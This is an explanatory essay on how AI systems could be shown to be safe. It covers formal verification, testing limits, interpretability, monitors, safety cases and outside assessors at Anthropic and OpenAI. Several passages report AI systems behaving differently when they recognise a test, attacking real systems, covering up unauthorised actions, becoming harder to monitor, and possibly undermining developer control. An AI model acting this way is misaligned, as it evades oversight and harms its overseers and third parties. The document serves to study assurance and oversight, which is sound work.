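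Many agents also save notes and read them in later sessions. If an agent notes on Monday that a customer prefers quick fixes, it may skip a check on Friday that it would have made without the note, even though its weights have not changed. Testing such an agent is as difficult as testing online learning, because the right result depends on a history the testers have not seen.

A stability proof like the F-15's does not help with an agent that saves notes, because nobody has an equation for how those notes affect its later decisions. A developer can cap the length of the notes, as NASA capped the weights, but even a one-sentence note can change a decision. The practical remedy is to remove the learning by clearing the memory before each task and keeping the instructions and tools fixed, so that the agent always starts from a tested state.

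### Too large to verify and too vague to specify

Even then, the user's question can vary without practical limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible questions of 1,000 tokens. The ACAS Xu networks had five inputs, each with a declared range, and nearby values usually described similar situations. Text has no such scale, since adding the word "not" barely changes a question but can reverse the right answer. A limit on how fast the output may change, the basis of the fuel gauge proof, is therefore of little use.

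The networks are also too large for formal verification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, argues that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. A model with three billion weights would have about 230,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a proof that treated the computer's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant to the real model.

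Better tools might eventually handle the size, but developers would still need a property to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a detailed model of it. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

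### Proving the output instead of the network

Dalrymple and colleagues still think that proof is the right goal for the most dangerous systems. They are a group of 17 researchers, including Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the AI's output.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
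3. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in that world model, either with a proof or with a limit on the probability of failure.

Bak and Tran's work on collision avoidance fits this pattern. Their world model was a set of equations of aircraft motion, their specification ruled out collisions, and their verifier was the backward search.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check. Ad hoc tests are at level 1 and automated attempts to provoke failures at level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a tester can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour a finite test leaves uncovered. In 2024, developers of the most advanced models relied mainly on independent testing and on people trying to provoke failures, both near the bottom of the scale.

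The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, as Boeing's monitor checked each planned route, so it does not need to look inside the network. Omohundro, one of the 17 researchers, recommends in a reply to a critic of the approach letting an untrusted AI supply a design together with a proof that the design is safe. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, and people need to trust only that program and the specification.

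The guarantee gets weaker the longer the AI acts. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 1,000, this gives 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000 steps. To guarantee 99.9% over 1,000 steps, the world model's chance of error must be at most about one in a million per step.

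### Can anyone build the world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can build world models good enough for the most serious dangers. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only errors in the program. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Biology is much harder to model. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

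*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the paper's co-authors, argues that the world model must be correct but need not be exact. For example, a model can support a proof by establishing that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup if they diverge. The operator can also deploy the AI for a limited time and shut it down unless it passes verification again.

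This answer is convincing for temperatures but much less so for conversations. A cautious model of a chatbot's user would have to allow for everything the user might do with an answer, so almost no useful answer would pass. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out a related difficulty with agents. Engineers may be able to prove that a program does what its owner wants, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would have to describe in advance every way of harming other systems.

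### A British programme changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this kind of work since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

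In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for producing proofs and models. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million for that part into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

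The programme now starts with cybersecurity. AI has made it more urgent to prevent attacks, and DARPA has already shown that formally verified components can withstand sustained attack, even on a crewed helicopter. One idea is a verified firewall for power grids and other infrastructure that communicates over the internet. For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup, as in the Simplex architecture, and a proof that covers the combination.

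These projects mostly use AI to build things that engineers can verify, which is more realistic than proving that a general-purpose model is safe. They would make infrastructure harder for both people and AI systems to attack. But a verified firewall is little help to a company that wants to use a language model to advise patients or run an office.

Ammann raises a further problem for any authority, which is that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system actually installed.

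### Work without a reference instrument

Proving an output correct is easier when it has to match a reference. If a language model translates a program into another programming language, the original program can serve as the reference, as the lookup table did for the fuel gauge. Dalrymple and colleagues list this as one of the more practical uses of their approach, although equivalence is harder to define when the two programs have very different structures.

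Most open-ended work has no such reference. If a manager asks for a report on why a pump keeps failing, several reports may be good, and no instrument measures which is best. Human experts can judge them but often disagree. Suppose two engineers give the same verdict on only 85% of reports. A model that always agreed with the first engineer would appear to be wrong 15% of the time when marked against the second, so this comparison cannot support a claim of one error in 1,000. A second language model would be a cheaper judge, but it may make the same mistakes as the first if developers trained both on similar text.

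### Tests that look like tests

Where a computer can check the answers, developers can run far more tests than an aircraft manufacturer can. A million independent tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million questions a day could still fail 300 times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

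Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this assumption could fail in a new way, because a model might behave better when it encounters features that occur only in tests. A runway detector can also encounter conditions in service that its tests didn't cover, but there is no reason to expect it to perform better because it is being tested.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post, describes evidence that the first step can happen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a method for translating a network's internal activity into English. The translations showed the model registering that it was in an evaluation on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An assessor therefore needs evidence before assuming that the model acted the same when it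 registered a test, although these figures do not show that it acted differently.

A cautious assessor could give no credit for tests that the model registers as tests. If these make up a share q of n tests and the model never fails, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in service becomes

3 ÷ ((1 − q) × n)

With 3,000 tests and q at 26%, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.35 in 1,000, which is tolerable. If q is 99%, the bound is about 1 in 10, and if q is 100%, the tests provide no evidence about performance in service. An average of 26% is less reassuring than it looks because tests for the most serious failures have to be staged, since nobody can give an agent a real chance to cause a disaster, and staged situations are probably the easiest to tell from real ones.

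Test cases taken from real use would reduce the problem, because a network with fixed weights gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same context. But few situations in real use could lead to disaster, and random samples under-represent people who deliberately look for failures. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got past its safeguards within a day of its release.

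The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to estimate the rate of catastrophic failures without having to observe one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track the structure that training adds to a network, use it to estimate that rate, and then train the model to reduce the estimate. This would avoid the limits of the rule of three, but Winer presents the plan as a hope, and researchers still have to develop the methods it needs.

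### Reading the network's internals

Winer's plan depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. If researchers could explain every part of a language model, reviewers might be able to trace requirements to its mechanisms, as they trace them to code in ordinary software.

Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards such an explanation for years. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

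A partial explanation of a network cannot replace tracing, which is meant to rule out unintended functions. The explanation may uncover one such function, but it cannot show that there are no others.

Partial explanations still help in investigating failures. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Internal activity can help investigators find the cause, much as a flight recorder does after a crash. Anthropic also bases some of its monitors on tools that translate this activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the translations can contain false claims, so auditors should confirm them by other means. The post also warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking translations will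 make them less useful as evidence.

Without tracing, more of the argument would have to rest on the development process. Learning assurance starts from a stated task, so developers can check whether their data covers it. But the developers of a language model collect text before anyone has decided what the model will be used for, so nobody can judge whether that text is complete. A company that builds a product on the model can control its own instructions, documents and tests, but it must rely on the model's developer for records of the original training.

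### Limiting what an agent can do

Monitors and independent layers are more promising because they don't depend on understanding the network. For example, a conventional program can hold any payment above £500 until a person approves it. Engineers can test that rule thoroughly, and the fallback only delays the payment. Other tasks need more careful planning. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable, so the operator has to work out in advance how to restore them.

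A program can measure the amount of a payment, but a harmful sentence has no comparable quantity to measure. Developers can have a second language model read the first model's output and written reasoning, but they must then justify relying on the second model. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

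Independent layers of protection work only if the agent cannot change them. A relief valve opens whatever the controller does, but a payment limit is equally dependable only if the agent has no permission to alter it. The operator also has to limit how often the layers must act. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous, it takes about 36 dangerous actions a year. If the layers miss one in 100 of these, one gets through roughly every three years. With an agent that works ten times as fast at the same error rate, one would get through about every three months.

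### Document search at Diablo Canyon

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California avoided most of these difficulties by giving a language model a narrow task. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) reports that the plant's owner, PG&E, was installing Neutron Enterprise, a tool from Atomic Canyon that searches the plant's records. PG&E called it the first generative AI to run on site at a US nuclear plant. The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (April 2025) says the tool was meant only to help workers navigate technical documents.

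PG&E told Business Insider (2026) that gathering the paperwork for one valve repair would typically take about 180 days, and that a team of the same size could do it within 40 days with the tool.

There is no public record of the NRC approving the tool, and a search aid for staff may not have needed approval. Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece, reports that the agency has no rules specifically for AI and considers its existing ones sufficient. It also counts PG&E among reactor owners that use AI in "live operational environments", which blurs the difference between searching documents and running a reactor. The NRC extended the plant's licences by 20 years in April 2026, according to the Department of Energy (2026), but a licence extension is not a finding about the plant's search software.

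Using a general-purpose model to search a nuclear plant's records provides much of what the model lacks on its own. The records and the questions staff ask about them can form a declared operating envelope. The original documents are a reference against which engineers can check the tool's answers. If the tool fails, staff can search by hand as they did before. The reactor's protection system is a separate layer that does not depend on the search results.

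An engineer can check a document that the tool finds but may never learn of one that it misses. If the missing document describes a modification to the valve, the repair could go wrong. In the terms of the industrial report on AI and functional safety, the tool is outside the safety function but might still affect it indirectly. PG&E could measure this risk the way EPA checks the Mahrt mill, by occasionally using the older method. If staff repeated 60 randomly chosen searches by hand and found nothing missing, they could be 95% confident that the tool misses something in no more than about 5% of searches. Each manual search would take some of the time the tool saves.

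The evidence for using the tool to search documents would not cover more demanding uses. Executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct role in building and operating nuclear plants. If it began to recommend repairs, the original documents would no longer be enough to check its answers, and PG&E would need a new operating envelope and new tests.

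The same applies to smaller changes, such as new instructions, tools or document collections, which can change a language model's behaviour as much as new weights can. If the supplier allows it, an operator can keep using one version until a replacement has passed its tests. A regulator could speed up re-approval by setting the requirements in advance, as EPA did for retraining at the Mahrt mill. For a search tool, it could fix how many questions with known answers a new version must answer correctly, with some of the questions kept from the developer.

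## Safety cases and outside assessors for frontier AI

A fixed pass mark suits a search tool, which has only one task, but nobody can list in advance everything that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) might do. Their developers have therefore begun to borrow the safety case, in which the company responsible for a system chooses its own argument that the system is safe and has to defend it. In British nuclear power, a regulator judges that argument and can refuse permission to operate, but frontier developers have been slower to adopt this kind of oversight than the safety case itself.

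### A fragment of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state how safe the system has to be, the arguments explain why it meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case applies. A reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Engineers also record doubts that could undermine a claim, which they call "defeaters", as in the title of *Defeater Cards* (2026).

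Suppose a developer has to show that its model will not help criminals break into well-defended networks. A small part of the case might look like this:

- Claim: a criminal who uses the model is very unlikely to get in.
- Argument: getting in requires an unknown flaw in well-maintained software, and the model cannot find one.
- Evidence: experts guided the model through 60 independent test tasks of this kind, and it failed every time.
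- Doubt: a criminal can try far more than 60 times.

Sixty failed tests do not rule out a serious risk. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 94% chance of failing all 60 tests, but a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts with it has a 63% chance of getting in. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate has to be below about 1 in 20,000, and demonstrating this takes about 60,000 tests without a success. The developer could instead block any account after 50 attempts, which reduces the number of tests to about 3,000. It would then need another claim, with its own evidence, that criminals cannot open more accounts.

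Writing the argument down makes such gaps easier to find, which is one of the main benefits Buhl and colleagues expect. Their sketch of a safety case for a frontier model treats the risk as unacceptable if the model has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that the risk is below this threshold would take 30 million years without such an event. The sketch relies instead on capability "red lines" chosen by experts, and on tests showing that the model does not cross them. The claim that the model meets the threshold is therefore only as reliable as the experts' judgement that a model below the red lines is that safe. Buhl and colleagues say the sketch is only an illustration and might not be sufficient for a real system.

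The scope in the sketch works like an operating envelope. It allows for one year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and a limited amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case.

### From British reactors to language models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Under the older system, companies followed detailed design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to look for dangers the rules did not mention. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. Buhl and colleagues note that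 in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence to build or operate.

People still dispute whether safety cases made the North Sea safer. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that recurring major accidents stopped after their introduction. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a consultant, wrote a rebuttal, *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because offshore companies changed their equipment and management over the same years and other countries drill in different conditions. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

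The proposals for frontier AI date mainly from 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe:

| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but will not |
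| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe |

The order roughly follows the growth of AI capabilities, because a developer needs the later arguments once inability no longer holds. The later arguments are also harder to support, because a developer can test for inability by trying to make the system succeed, but trustworthiness is a claim about what the system will do in untested situations.

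The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic in the same year. Its researchers have since published a sketch of a safety case based on control measures and, in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also included safety cases in their safety policies.

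Anthropic's published "risk reports" come close to being safety cases. In October 2025 and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two reports on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) then reviewed the part of a third report in which Anthropic argues that the catastrophic risk from models automating AI research is low. For this review, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR later updated its review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. The exchange resembled one between an inspector and a licence applicant, except that METR could not withhold a licence.

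OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

### Flexibility and its price

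Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases mainly because regulators do not yet know which rules to write. Experts cannot say precisely which tests or training methods make a frontier model safe enough, and a rule could be out of date before it takes effect. It makes sense for the developer to carry the burden of proof because it knows most about the model. However, a reviewer has to judge each case individually. Outsiders find these judgments harder to check than compliance with a published rule, and a weak case may pass because the reviewer is friendly to the company or relies on it for information.

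Feakins and colleagues, writing from safety engineering, support safety cases for AI but think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, while most AI proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they passed their tests. They also object that one published template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, omitting the argument that should connect the two. The fragment above shows why that argument is needed, since its 60 failures looked convincing until someone asked how they related to a determined criminal.

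OpenAI's proposal addresses part of this criticism because it covers training as well as release. It doesn't help with decisions the company made before training, such as what data to collect.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for decades, want stricter arguments. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they recommend that each step of an argument be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. They accept that this can require more evidence. In the fragment, the developer would have to add and defend the claim that the test tasks represent everything a criminal might try. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they apply experience with aircraft and other critical systems to frontier AI. They worry that developers consider too little of the system around the model and do not say clearly enough how much risk is tolerable.

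Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, criticizes AI companies more harshly, saying they use the language of her field while weakening its thresholds. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a partial counterexample, since its numerical limit is strict, but no authority holds a company to it. Frontier developers largely write their own thresholds and can revise them, whereas the FAA sets the thresholds for aircraft manufacturers, who cannot rewrite a limit when a design comes close to it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been rewriting its safety framework since one of its models came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks, though the new version may be stricter.

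### What the Nimrod inquiry found

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared most of the aircraft's safety case, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him. The people involved had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years.

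In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson argues that someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers who follow the argument share this confirmation bias. She adds that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge every argument on its own terms. She prefers prescriptive rules based on past accidents.

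Supporters of safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it credible, and Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case without this bias. Habli and colleagues reject the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, and they have good grounds for established industries such as railways and nuclear power. But the objection may apply to frontier AI, since Habli is also one of the three critics who now find that AI developers concentrate on the end of development.

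The inquiry recommended reforming safety cases, not abolishing them. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, Haddon-Cave wanted the military to do the work in-house instead of leaving it to contractors, keep the documents short, and call them "risk cases" to remind people that the purpose was to manage risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea of risk cases.

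Leveson's diagnosis applies to frontier AI better than her remedy does. A developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe can easily assume, as the Nimrod's engineers did, that the next one is safe. But rules based on past accidents require a long record from similar systems, and frontier models change within months. A reviewer whose job is to attack the safety argument is a more practical protection. A summary of the mailing-list debate lists the view that safety cases make strong adversarial review more necessary.

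### A veto that depended on Boeing's information

In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why confirmation bias did not affect civil aviation, where the FAA lets approved engineers, many of them employed by the manufacturer, check compliance on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX soon provided evidence that confirmation bias could affect civil aviation too.

Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The software acted on one sensor at a time. The FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but Boeing had rated a malfunction of the software as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. The FAA had delegated much of the certification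 work to Boeing employees. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA had the power to refuse approval all along, and after the second crash it grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Before the crashes, that power was of little use because the authority relied on the company for its picture of the danger. Access to information and the power to refuse are therefore separate safeguards, and a reviewer needs both. Aviation and nuclear regulators have the power but sometimes lack the information. Frontier AI's new assessors are in the opposite position:

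| Arrangement | Who makes the argument | Who judges it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | Manufacturer | FAA or EASA, partly through the manufacturer's staff | FAA or EASA |
| British nuclear plants | Operator | ONR | ONR |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | METR and others | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee |
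| White House accord | Each company | An auditor it hires and a committee of its board | The company |

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access to its internal systems similar to what an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own shares in the company. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

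Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the following month, shows how much that exception can cover. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and the report lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

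Readers therefore cannot repeat METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement. EPA, by contrast, printed the Mahrt paper mill's test results, so outsiders can see the correlation that fell short of the agency's own limit. Only METR and Anthropic could notice a similar error in the removed evidence. Redaction need not be this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, with noted exceptions.

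### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September 2026, after the company's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations. METR is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

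Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

1. Training did not give models a reason to undermine control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
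3. Models have not tried it during use inside the company.
4. The company would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims could serve as the outline of a safety case. They depend on each other, because a clean record under the second and third claims is weaker evidence if the fourth is false.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review by Transluce staff of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each staff member, decides on requests for further access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and will report what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. But it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include models more capable than any on the market. The full findings go to the safety committee of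 the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics making much the same point. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

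The restriction on conversations matters because employees often know about undocumented problems. Some Boeing employees had doubts about the 737 MAX that did not reach the people who could have acted on them. An assessor who sees only the documents the company selects is likely to review the argument the company wanted to make.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but harder to justify if the company can release the model in the meantime.

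None of the four organisations can stop a release or a training run. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, even the internal safety group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees those decisions.

### Auditors by the end of the year

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, have agreed on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review their compliance with the accord.

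The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company chooses its auditor and writes the internal standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules even if those rules are weak. An assessor of industrial equipment can at least check the work against IEC 61508, a standard that no single manufacturer controls.

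A government could strengthen this system without immediately creating a licence for AI. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could start by requiring developers to submit safety cases, without having the power to block a release. Regulators would learn to judge the arguments and could receive stronger powers later if the evidence justified them. They would also need their own experts, but Buhl and colleagues expect most of the relevant expertise to remain inside the companies.
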